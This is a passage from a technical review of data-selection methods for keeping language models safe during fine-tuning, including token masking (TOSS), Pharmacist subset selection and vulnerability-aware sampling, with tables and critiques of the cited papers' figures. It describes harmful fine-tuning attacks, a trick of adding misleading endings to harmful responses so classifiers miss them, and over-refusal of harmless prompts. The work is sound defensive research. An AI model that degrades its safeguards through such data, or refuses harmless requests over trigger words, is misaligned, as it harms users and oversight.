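The main experiment used SEAL's mixture of SlimOrca examples and harmful red-teaming exchanges. TOSS dropped 10 per cent of the tokens, while SEAL and DSIR each dropped 10 per cent of the examples. The table gives win rates, where 50 per cent means no better than training on everything.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: HH / HEx-PHI / SlimOrca | Llama-2-7b-Chat: HH / HEx-PHI / SlimOrca |
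|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 52.5 / 65.0 / 48.0 | 48.0 / 49.2 / 52.7 |
| DSIR | 67.4 / 60.8 / 53.8 | 63.7 / 57.0 / 52.0 |
| SEAL | 58.2 / 68.8 / 57.4 | 58.6 / 50.3 / 52.5 |
| TOSS | 88.8 / 87.5 / 68.4 | 83.2 / 69.9 / 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 / 93.8 / 68.9 | 87.0 / 74.4 / 60.7 |

On HEx-PHI, TOSS beat SEAL by 19 to 20 points on both models, and it also did better on SlimOrca. Dropping random tokens scored 65.0, which is a reason for some caution because it is not clear why that would make Llama-3 safer. Differences between training runs may explain part of the smaller gaps.

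SEAL was also at a disadvantage because it discarded only 10 per cent of the examples, when about 20 per cent were harmful. Even a perfect ranking would have left half of the harmful examples in the data. However, discarding more would probably not have closed the gap. When Shen and colleagues discarded 20 per cent in their own experiment, SEAL's win rates on Llama-3 were within 4 points of those in the table. TOSS also did better at every discard share the researchers tried.

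Llama-3 trained on all the data had an attack success rate of 87.0 per cent on HEx-PHI, where an attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. SEAL reduced the rate to 73.9 per cent, TOSS to 54.5 and TOSS-Pro to 43.6. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the fine-tuned models sometimes refused in unusual words that the search could miss. For example, one refusal to help drug people's food began "Oh no, little one!" On a harm scale of 1 to 5, the average ratings were 4.2 for all the data, 3.0 for SEAL, 2.7 for TOSS and 2.1 for TOSS-Pro. TOSS was only slightly safer than SEAL on this scale.

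False refusals stayed at about 1 per cent, though only on ordinary SlimOrca prompts.

TOSS kept its advantage over SEAL when more of the data was harmful. With half the examples harmful, TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI was 69.4 per cent and SEAL's was 65.2; with 70 per cent harmful, the rates were 69.5 and 59.9. On a mixture of 45,000 mathematics problems and 11,000 harmful exchanges, TOSS reached 93.2 per cent and SEAL 53.0. Accuracy on GSM8K was 63.0 per cent with TOSS, 60.6 with SEAL and 58.6 with all the data.

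The evidence for TOSS is weakest on the data that best fits the argument for it. The researchers combined SlimOrca with 400 identity-shifting examples and the harmless-looking examples that He and colleagues had found to weaken refusals. On HEx-PHI, TOSS had a win rate of 55.8 per cent and SEAL had 55.6, which gives little support to the claim that TOSS can find the damaging tokens inside harmless examples. TOSS beat SEAL by 5.7 points on HH and 8.2 points on SlimOrca, so it kept more useful material.

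### How much of the gain comes from working with tokens

TOSS uses a different score from SEAL as well as a different unit of selection. It also uses more information, because its safety-degraded model was trained on Anthropic red-teaming data, the source of the harmful examples in the mixture, while SEAL had only safe examples.

To test whether selecting tokens works better than selecting whole examples, the researchers averaged the TOSS score over each example and discarded the highest-scoring examples. This version had a substantially worse trade-off between safety and utility, which suggests that selecting tokens helps. But when a fifth of the examples are harmful, a filter that can discard only 10 per cent of examples has to leave many harmful ones untouched, whereas a token filter with the same limit can remove the worst tokens from all of them. A fairer comparison would let each version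 discard the share that works best for it.

The tests that dropped random tokens, or an equal share of tokens from each response, show that dropping tokens instead of whole examples is not enough on its own. The filter also has to find the right tokens and drop more of them from bad examples.

Stronger evidence for token selection comes from pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They trained 521-million-parameter models after removing 3 to 50 per cent of the tokens from the data with either a token classifier or a document classifier. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. They varied the amount removed for both methods, so a badly chosen cutoff can't explain the result. However,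 medical terms are easier to label than tokens that weaken refusals, so the advantage may be smaller in safety work.

### Extra training and no shorter sequences

A developer using TOSS has to train two extra models and run each over the whole dataset. For 10,000 examples and two epochs of fine-tuning, ordinary training takes as much compute as 60,000 forward passes. Scoring with two reference models of the same size adds 20,000, not counting the compute needed to train them. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro add another 20,000 for rescoring, plus further training of the safety-degraded model. Each round rescores the data with only that model, since the utility-oriented losses don't change.

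Masking saves almost no computation, because masked tokens stay in the sequence and the model still has to process them to predict the tokens that follow. Discarding 10 per cent of the examples would have reduced the 60,000 passes to 54,000.

Developers can reuse a mask on other models that split text into the same tokens. Using the mask made for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TOSS had a HEx-PHI win rate of 66.9 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 51.4 per cent for SEAL. On the 1-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 69.9 per cent, only 3.8 points above that of DSIR, which doesn't need a language model.

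*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for an extra reference model among the main limitations of token selection. TOSS accepts this requirement because repairs that take less computation failed on its data. SafetyLock, which steers a fine-tuned model's activations without further training, had a HEx-PHI win rate of 50.3 per cent, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the fine-tuned model, had a win rate of 44.0 per cent.

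### What the model learns from masked text

A masked token is no longer a training target, but it stays in the context for every later token. In the jar example, the model still learns to write "it open" after "force". If TOSS masked the compliant opening of a harmful answer but kept some of the instructions, training would teach the model to continue such an answer, but not to start one.

Rathi and Radford tested how much this matters in pretraining. For some models they masked the loss on medical tokens but left the text visible, and for others they also replaced each of those tokens with a placeholder. They then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took about four times as much text when the tokens had been replaced as when only the loss had been masked. Seeing the medical tokens in pretraining, even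 without being trained to predict them, evidently made medicine easier for the models to learn later.

Hiding the tokens also made refusals easier to train. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model with masked tokens refused them slightly less often. Neither refused general questions noticeably more often.

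The effect could be smaller in fine-tuning, because an aligned model has already learned about harmful subjects and the aim is to preserve its refusals. Hiding tokens also means the model has to learn the useful words with gaps in their context. TOSS only masks the loss, and its experiments do not test hiding tokens.

Another option is to give the unsafe parts a different target. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a safety classifier to estimate, as a response unfolds, the probability v that it is safe so far. The loss for each token is then

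v × ordinary loss + (1 − v) × λ × KL(model being trained, original model)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. At v = 0.95 the model mostly learns to copy the response, and at v = 0.05 training mostly holds it to the original model's predictions. A harmful passage therefore becomes an occasion to preserve the original behaviour, whereas under TOSS its masked tokens contribute nothing to the loss. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, also constrain safety-related tokens during fine-tuning.

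The method in *Shape it Up!* needs no harmful reference model, but it depends on the classifier. The same paper shows that a classifier can fail when it judges only whole examples. Adding a misleading ending to every harmful response raised the share that one classifier missed from 3 to 34 per cent. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the examples that the classifier rated safe, had a safety score of 14.8 per cent on AdvBench, compared with 79.2 per cent without the added endings. Judging the response in stages catches these responses because the harmful part receives a low score before the reassuring ending appears.

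## Cutting the safety data down to a core subset

The safety filters described so far work on task data, so a developer can run them only once that data exists. A developer can choose safety data before knowing what the task data will be. This suits companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, which first train a model on safety data (the alignment stage) and then fine-tune it on the examples each customer uploads. Some uploads contain harmful examples, which the customer may have included on purpose.

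Researchers have designed several kinds of safety training to withstand such uploads, but these can double or triple the computation. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a core subset of the safety data that would protect a model as well as the whole dataset does. It tries to find the examples that contribute most to safe behaviour, without using any customer's data.

### TaskVary: safety data unlike the task

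Liu and colleagues knew of only one earlier method for selecting safety data, which they call TaskVary. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) described it in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They suspected that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples close to the customer's task would collapse more easily under further training, so their method keeps the safety examples that least resemble the task data. The company therefore needs the task data before it can select the safety examples.

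Hsiung and colleagues compare hidden states as He and colleagues did, but take them from a model with no safety training. They score each safety example by its average similarity to the task examples.

The experiments used the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and a pool of about 7,700 safety examples. The table shows harmful scores after fine-tuning on each task. The harmful score here is the percentage of responses to HEx-PHI requests that a moderation model judged unsafe.

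| Model and task data | Whole pool | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 32.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, summaries of chats | 29.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, 100 harmful examples | 64.0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 38.0% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, summaries of chats | 53.3% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B, 100 harmful examples | 73.3% | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |

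Hsiung and colleagues report a reduction of up to 10.33 points, the gap between the most and least similar sets for the 13B model on chat summaries. Most gains over random selection were much smaller, and with about 300 test requests, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points. But the direction was fairly consistent. The least similar set beat the random one in 14 of 16 comparisons, counting a second set of tests with 1,000 safety examples. Training on the whole pool was safer than training on any of the 5,000-example subsets in the table, by as much as 17 points over the least similar set.

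### How Pharmacist weights the safety data

Pharmacist uses two nested problems, as SEAL does, but it puts the weights on safety examples instead of task examples. It also simulates an attack before measuring how safe the model is:

minimise over w: f(θ* − α∇h(θ*)), where θ* is the θ that minimises Σᵢ γᵢ(w) gᵢ(θ)

Here gᵢ is the loss on safety example i, and γᵢ is its weight, computed from the adjustable numbers w with a softmax, as in SEAL. The other two losses are computed on 200 harmful requests. The harmful loss h measures how improbable harmful answers are under the model, and the validation loss f does the same for safe answers. A step of size α against ∇h makes the harmful answers more probable, much as training on a customer's harmful data would. The best weights leave f low after this step.

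Instead of retraining the model for every choice of weights, Pharmacist starts from a model θ₀ that has had 200 steps of safety training, and takes a single weighted step:

θ* ≈ θ₀ − η Σᵢ γᵢ ∇gᵢ(θ₀)

Suppose wⱼ rises slightly. Example j gains weight and the others lose some, because the total is fixed. The parameters therefore move according to how ∇gⱼ differs from the weighted mean gradient, ḡ = Σᵢ γᵢ∇gᵢ:

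∂θ*/∂wⱼ = −η γⱼ (∇gⱼ − ḡ)

This movement also changes the harmful step, since the model now takes that step from a different place. If θ′ stands for the parameters after the harmful step, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂wⱼ = −η γⱼ ∇f(θ′)ᵀ (I − αH)(∇gⱼ − ḡ)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of h, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how ∇h changes as the parameters move. Replacing H with the identity avoids computing it and turns I − αH into the plain number 1 − α. Moving w against the gradient then gives the update:

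change in wⱼ = η_w (1 − α) η γⱼ ∇f(θ′) · (∇gⱼ − ḡ)

where η_w is the learning rate for the weights. When α is less than 1, an example gains weight if its gradient, less the weighted mean gradient, points along the validation gradient taken after the harmful step. Training on such an example would counteract more of the simulated damage than training on an average one.

Suppose three safety examples have equal weights and gradients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the mean gradient is (0.5, 0.5). If the validation gradient is (0.6, 0.2) before the harmful step, its inner products with each example's gradient minus the mean are 0.2, −0.2 and 0, so the first example gains weight. If the harmful step mainly weakens the refusals that the second example teaches, the validation gradient after that step might become (0.2, 0.8). The inner products are then −0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the second example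 gains weight instead.

The printed equations are less exact than this derivation. One multiplies terms that the chain rule adds, and the next includes both the Hessian and the factor 1 − α, though that factor appears only after something else replaces the Hessian. Liu and colleagues also mention scaling the harmful gradient to a fixed length, but their objective omits this step. These discrepancies matter little at their usual setting of α = 0.1, where the factor is 0.9 for every example. But they also tried α = 1, which makes the printed update zero, and α = 5, which reverses its sign and favours the least useful examples. Dropping the Hessian altogether, the more common shortcut, would avoid this problem.

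A more basic limitation is that the model returns to θ₀ after every update. The weights therefore reflect the value of one training step from θ₀, but the safety training that follows selection takes about 10,000 steps.

### Harmful scores after an attack

Liu and colleagues started their main experiment from Llama2-7B, a base model with no safety training. Their full safety dataset had 11,604 examples from BeaverTails, and each selection method kept 5,000. After safety training, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 task examples, normally 900 GSM8K mathematics problems and 100 harmful examples. A moderation model then judged each model's responses to 1,000 new harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses it judged unsafe when harmful examples made up three different shares of the task data. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K.

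| Safety data | No harmful task data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | Accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,604 | 57.5% | 62.5% | 65.1% | 12.7% |
| Random 5,000 | 59.7% | 65.1% | 68.7% | 12.6% |
| TaskVary 5,000 | 76.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 13.2% |
| Pharmacist 5,000 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 13.6% |

With 1,000 test requests, a score near 62 per cent has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1000), or about 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. At 10 per cent harmful data, Pharmacist's lead of 1.2 points over the full dataset could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 3.8 points over random selection is suggestive but not conclusive, and its lead of 16.9 points over TaskVary is far too large to be due to chance. These standard errors cover only the choice of test requests. A second training run or another random subset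 would add more variation.

The accuracy gains are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues report that Pharmacist raised average accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the full dataset. They give the full dataset's average as 11.00 per cent, but their five results for it average 11.62 per cent, which reduces the gain to 2.2 points.

All the scores in the table are very high. A model trained on Pharmacist's subset still gave unsafe responses to about six in ten harmful requests. It gave nearly as many when the task data contained nothing harmful, so the attack can't account for most of them. Either the safety training had never worked well, or training on the mathematics problems had undone it.

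Results with a second dataset suggest that the choice of safety data matters more than the selection method. The RepNoise-Refusal dataset has 5,018 examples that answer harmful requests with refusals, and each selection method kept 2,500 of them. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics alone, all the models had harmful scores below 5 per cent. With 10 per cent harmful data, the scores were 19.1 per cent for the full dataset, 26.5 for random selection, 23.2 for TaskVary and 21.4 for Pharmacist. Replacing BeaverTails with RepNoise-Refusal lowered the harmful score by about 40 points, roughly ten times as much as replacing random selection with Pharmacist on BeaverTails. Even with refusals, every score was above 50 per cent when 30 per cent of the task data was harmful.

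Pharmacist beats random selection more clearly on this dataset, by 5.1 points with 10 per cent harmful data. Averaged over five levels of harmful data, it scored 25.9 per cent, the same as the full dataset, with half the examples.

TaskVary was about as safe as random selection on the refusal data, which makes its failure on BeaverTails more surprising. Liu and colleagues say only that dissimilarity is not enough in complex datasets. Perhaps the BeaverTails examples least like mathematics problems were often poor examples of safe behaviour. Hsiung and colleagues avoided that risk by using responses from a safety-trained model, Llama-2-7b-Chat.

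The moderation model's judgements are also debatable. Liu and colleagues print several responses to a teacher who wants to ask a student on a date. Two of them included advice to keep professional boundaries. One, from a model trained on random safety data, also suggested asking the school whether a relationship would be appropriate, and the moderation model labelled it unethical. The other, from a model trained on Pharmacist's subset, suggested joining a club to get to know the student, and the moderation model labelled it harmless.

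### Sensitivity to settings

Pharmacist's result in the main experiment depends heavily on the harmful step size. At 0.1, the harmful score was 61.3 per cent. The other five values that Liu and colleagues tried, from 0 to 5, averaged 65.2, almost exactly the score for random selection. Two of those values may have disabled or reversed the update, but the scores at 0.01 and 0.5 were also high, at 65.6 and 65.9. It is odd that only one step size helped if the method works by simulating an attack.

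Changing the number of harmful requests used for reference did less damage. The harmful score ranged from 61.3 to 63.8 per cent with anywhere from 5 to 500 requests, below the 65.1 of random selection. The batch size in the inner problem mattered more. A batch of one example gave 58.7 per cent and a batch of ten gave 61.3, but batches of two, five and eight all gave about 66. Across the 14 alternative values for these three settings, the harmful score averaged 64.1 per cent, only one point lower than random selection. Some of Pharmacist's apparent gain may therefore come from choosing settings that happened to do well on the test.

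Results on new tasks and models are a fairer test because Liu and colleagues kept the settings fixed. The table shows harmful scores when 10 per cent of the task data is harmful.

| Model and task | All safety data | Random | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, classifying news | 59.9% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama2-7B, judging sentiment | 59.0% | 66.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 60.4% | 63.7% | 61.0% |
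| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.1% | 61.6% | 57.6% |

Pharmacist's harmful score fell between those of the full dataset and random selection every time. Cutting the data at random raised the score by 3 to 8 points, and Pharmacist avoided between half and four-fifths of that rise. These results are reasonable evidence that Pharmacist picks better subsets than random selection does, but they give no reason to think that a subset protects a model better than all the data.

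Pharmacist did less well on task performance. In Liu and colleagues' figures, its accuracy averaged 42.2 per cent across the three models, compared with 43.6 for random selection and 43.3 for TaskVary, although they write that Pharmacist had the highest average. They did not test over-refusal.

The experiments also do not establish why the selected examples help. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to removing low-quality and unimportant examples, but they do not describe what Pharmacist kept or dropped. They measured the loss on harmful examples during the attack, but in one place they treat a higher loss as a sign of resistance, and in another they report that Pharmacist's model had a lower loss and call that resistance too.

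Repeating the selection and training with different random seeds would settle some of these doubts. The project's GitHub page has scripts meant to reproduce all the experiments, but no one seems to have published an independent replication.

### Combining the subset with stronger defences

Liu and colleagues also used the 5,000 examples with four defences that change how safety training works:

- Vaccine disturbs the model's hidden states in whatever direction most raises the loss on safe answers, so that the model learns to give those answers even when its hidden states later drift.
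- T-Vaccine does this only in the layers that respond most strongly to harmful data, which saves memory.
- RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, to remove information that an attacker could use to restore harmful abilities.
- Booster simulates a training step on harmful data and penalises the model if that step makes harmful answers much more probable.

Pharmacist uses a simulated attack to choose data, while Booster uses the same kind of attack to change the training loss. Pharmacist shares some authors with Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster. The table shows Llama2-7B's harmful scores in the standard mathematics test.

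| Safety training | All safety data | Random | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.5% | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Vaccine | 52.0% | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| T-Vaccine | 54.6% | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| RepNoise | 67.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| Booster | 61.4% | 65.1% | 63.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the results for RepNoise and T-Vaccine, where the harmful score was 2.6 and 3.3 points lower with Pharmacist's subset than with the full dataset. It leaves out Vaccine and Booster, where the full dataset was better by 1.8 and 2.0 points. None of these differences is much larger than its standard error. Averaged over the four defences, the harmful score was nearly the same with the full dataset (58.8 per cent) as with Pharmacist's subset (58.3 per cent). Random selection averaged 60.3 per cent. With T-Vaccine, random selection also beat the full dataset, so most of that gain did not come from Pharmacist's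 choice of examples.

The choice of defence had a larger effect than the choice of subset. On the full dataset, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by over 10 points, Booster lowered it by 1, and RepNoise raised it. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a test with mathematics problems, where the harmful score was 41.6 per cent with plain safety training, 34.7 with Vaccine, 41.0 with Booster and 41.8 with RepNoise. Booster did better when the task was judging sentiment, so its value seems to depend on the task.

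T-Vaccine's harmful score also depended on the amount of data. It was 51.3 per cent with 5,000 examples and 64.3 per cent with 1,000, so a much smaller subset would have lost most of the protection.

A survey of attacks and defences, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), finds that all these defences depend on careful tuning and weaken as the share of harmful data grows. For example, Liu and colleagues set the strength of Vaccine's disturbance to 2, while *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) chose 5 after trying several values. The survey also notes that RepNoise can fail after even a small change in the type of harm, and that most tests use harmful data similar to what the developers prepared for. The Pharmacist experiments have the same weakness as those tests, because the attack data and the test requests both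 came from BeaverTails, and the reference requests came from an expanded version of it.

Testing a model before customers fine-tune it can't show which defence will last. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models trained with Vaccine, Booster or a combination of the two all refused every harmful prompt at first. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, they refused 30, 50 and 20 per cent of them respectively. The combination had the lowest refusal rate but produced the safest content by a moderation score, so the ranking of the defences also depends on whether a developer measures refusals or the safety of the content.

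### When selection saves time

Selecting the 5,000 examples took 3.87 hours on an A100 processor. Liu and colleagues say that Pharmacist reduces total training time by 51.63 per cent, but that figure excludes selection time. A first plain run, including selection and the customer's fine-tuning, took 5.46 hours with Pharmacist and 3.31 hours with the full dataset.

Selection pays for itself when the hours saved over several rounds of safety training exceed the hours spent on it:

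number of runs × (hours on full data − hours on subset) > 3.87

For plain fine-tuning, Pharmacist shortens each run by 3.01 − 1.29 = 1.72 hours, before counting selection time. Including selection, two runs take 6.45 hours with Pharmacist and 6.02 on the full dataset. Three runs take 7.74 hours with Pharmacist and 9.03 on the full dataset, so selection saves time overall from the third run. The table applies the same calculation to the other defences.

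| Safety training | Full data | Subset | Hours saved per run | Selection pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.01 | 1.29 | 1.72 | third run |
| Vaccine | 6.02 | 2.58 | 3.44 | second run |
| T-Vaccine | 7.27 | 3.08 | 4.19 | first run |
| Booster | 9.18 | 3.95 | 5.23 | first run |
| RepNoise | 9.96 | 4.30 | 5.66 | first run |

Only repeated safety training counts towards this total. Serving more customers does not add to it, because each customer's fine-tuning takes 0.30 hours with either dataset. A company might repeat safety training to test different settings or add new general data, but many companies would need only one final run.

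Liu and colleagues suggest that other developers could save the selection time by downloading the chosen examples and training different models on them, but they did not test this. For Gemma and Qwen, they reran the selection with the model they were about to train, so it is unknown how well a subset chosen with Llama would protect either one.

Random selection saves just as many hours per run and needs no preparation. Pharmacist's 3.87 hours of preparation lower the harmful score by perhaps 2 to 5 points compared with random selection, and a company could often get the same improvement by training on everything, which takes at most 10 hours on one processor for a dataset of this size. Pharmacist makes more sense for a company with a much larger safety dataset, a slow defence and many training runs ahead, although nobody has shown that its advantage holds at that scale.

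### Keeping all the safety data

The closest rival to Pharmacist keeps all the safety data and changes how often the model trains on each example. Chen and colleagues suspected that models forget some safety examples more easily than others. To find them, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca mixed with 10 per cent harmful data, and repeatedly checked its answers to the requests in the safety dataset. They called an example vulnerable if the model's answer turned from safe to harmful at any check, and robust otherwise. Many of the same examples were vulnerable in all three tasks tested, so a company could identify them in advance without a customer's data.

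The vulnerable group is smaller, so ordinary training gives it less influence. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) corrects this by sampling more often from whichever group the model currently handles worse. If qᵢ is the probability of sampling from group i and fᵢ is a loss that measures how badly the model does on that group, the new probability is

qᵢ × exp(η fᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(η fⱼ)

If both groups start with a probability of 0.5, the losses are 1.2 for the vulnerable group and 0.8 for the robust one, and η is 1, the vulnerable group's probability rises to 0.60. The loss fᵢ also measures how well the model does after a small harmful change to its parameters, and this part gets more weight as training goes on.

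Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 2,000 safety examples and attacked it with sentiment data that was 10 per cent harmful. The harmful score was 32.9 per cent after plain safety training and 20.0 after VAA. They also tried versions of VAA that used the two groups differently:

| Safety data used | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Robust group only | 34.0% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Both groups, without separating them | 26.4% |
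| Both groups, sampled by VAA | 20.0% |

The vulnerable examples were more useful than the other group, which supports the idea that some safety data matters more than the rest. But training on them alone produced a much less safe model than VAA's sampling from both groups. Even the less important examples seem to add some protection, which is a reason for caution about core subsets in general. This result doesn't directly test Pharmacist, whose subset may include examples of both kinds, and neither paper compares the two methods.

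There is also evidence, which Pharmacist lacks, that VAA's groups of examples can be reused with a different model. Chen and colleagues found the groups with Llama 2 and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, which lowered its harmful score from 33.1 to 22.1 per cent after five epochs of fine-tuning on harmful data. VAA takes about one and a half times as much computation as plain safety training on the same data, not counting the trial attack used to sort the examples. Vaccine takes about twice as much and Booster three times.

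Other researchers change the safety data. In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues adapt ordinary texts to counteract harmful examples in a customer's data. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the aligned model generate its own safety data. A separate classifier checks the responses, and the model is instructed to refuse wherever it first answered unsafely. The process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 processor, and the developer can reuse the data for many tasks. The method requires a model that already has some safety training, whereas Liu and colleagues trained theirs from a base model.

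## Choosing the one per cent of safety data to mix into a task

A developer can also mix safety examples into the task data, so that one training run teaches both the task and safety, without a separate alignment stage. This works for someone who has only the finished model and their own dataset. There is often only about one safety example for every hundred task examples, so choosing them poorly can do a lot of harm.

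### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how much safety data a general instruction dataset needs. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, then trained low-rank adapters on LLaMA-7B. To make the safety examples, they took harmful questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had GPT-3.5 reword each one as an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. They didn't use the existing responses in red-teaming datasets, because these were often generic and didn't properly refuse.

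Without safety data, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. General ability hardly changed. ChatGPT preferred the model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 30 per cent of the time without safety data and 33 per cent of the time with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the margin of error.

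The main drawback was over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious about more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" *XSTest* attributes this behaviour to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words like "shoot" or "kill" whatever the sentence means. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few harmless requests containing such words.

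The wording of the safety examples also mattered. "How do I break into a house?" and "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" are requests for the same information, but a model trained on safety examples phrased as questions was less safe against malicious instructions than one trained on examples phrased as instructions. A safety set may therefore need to cover different phrasings as well as different kinds of harm.

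These experiments started from base models, which had no trained refusals to lose. The experiments are good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but weaker evidence about how many examples are needed to preserve refusals in an aligned model.

### Four kinds of safety example

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which examples in Bianchi and colleagues' safety data were doing the work. They used a classifier to sort the 2,483 examples into four kinds:

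- a harmful request that the response refuses
- a harmful request that the response answers in a safe way
- a harmless request that the response refuses
- a harmless request that the response answers

Researchers tested each kind of example separately by adding 50 random ones to 20,000 Alpaca examples, and they repeated the test ten times. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same whichever kind they added.

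Their selection methods also spread the budget across categories of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. The simplest draws equally from each category. Another, Cossim, compares each candidate with a reference set for each category, assigns it to the closest category, and keeps the most similar candidates. The table shows average harm ratings for Llama 2 7B on a scale from 0 to 4, by the number of safety examples added. The average rating without safety data was 2.37.

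| Selection | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced categories | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Balanced categories, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Cossim, refusals only | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Pham and colleagues' headline claim is that adding 0.05 per cent more training data reduces harm by up to 41 per cent. They repeat it in the abstract of the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025). The 41 per cent matches Cossim's fall from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples. But 100 examples are 0.5 per cent of 20,000, so the 0.05 per cent figure appears to be ten times too small.

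Selection also accounts for only part of the improvement in the figure, since 100 random examples reduced the rating by 22 per cent. Cossim's result with 100 examples may have been lucky too, since it comes from a single run and the rating was slightly worse with 150.

Balanced sampling of refusals is more convincing because the researchers repeated it. With 150 examples, it lowered the rating from 1.48 to 1.19 compared with random selection, and it lowered the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a separate set of attacks, from 27.4 to 20.4 per cent. Most of the advantage had disappeared by 500 examples. Even at 150, interpolating between the random results suggests that about 55 more random examples would have had the same effect. That is so little extra training that selection is worthwhile here mainly if good safety examples are scarce or if using fewer of them reduces over-refusal, which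 Pham and colleagues found rose with the number of safety examples.

The table doesn't fully separate the effects of the two ideas, because it has no row for random refusals. With 100 examples, balancing the categories had almost no effect until the researchers also restricted the choice to refusals, so the restriction may account for most of the gain. The method also helped aligned models. With 50 examples, Llama-3-Instruct's rating was 1.14 with balanced refusals and 1.28 with random examples. For Mistral, the method's advantage nearly disappeared at 100 examples, where the rating was 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.72 with random examples.

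### Learning rate and the model's starting point

The amount of safety data a task needs depends on how much damage the training would otherwise do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *DataRx* before designing their selection method. The same group developed DataShield, a filter that removes task examples which increase compliance. They trained adapters on three aligned models, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002, for seven tasks: two kinds of mathematics, sentence completion, common-sense reasoning, medical questions, code and English-to-Chinese translation.

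The higher learning rate caused much larger losses of safety in all three models and on most tasks. The first-order rule explains this, since a learning rate ten times as high makes each step about ten times as long. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a user who tunes only for accuracy could choose the more dangerous setting without noticing. Qi and colleagues had seen extra damage on Alpaca with smaller batches and a smaller increase in learning rate, from 0.00002 to 0.00005.

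The starting model also mattered. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 65.5 per cent on DirectHarm4, compared with 12.75 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 9.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues use these results to dispute *Do as I do (safely)*, in which Eiras, Petrov and colleagues concluded that well-meaning users are unlikely to make a model harmful by training it on a narrow task. They think the earlier work used safer models and more cautious learning rates. Both conclusions could be right for the settings each group tested. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that training on mathematics, sentiment or code made attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral succeed more often, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view. However, the paper links to the base version of Llama 2, which has little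 safety training to lose.

### Finding refusals the model lacks

DataRx rests on the idea that a safety example is most useful if the model doesn't already behave as the example teaches. Zhang and colleagues first tested this by giving three models harmful requests from the Aegis safety dataset. They called a request easy if the model refused it and hard if the model gave an unsafe response. They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the models on either the easy or the hard requests. In all three models, training on the hard requests gave lower attack success than training on the easy ones.

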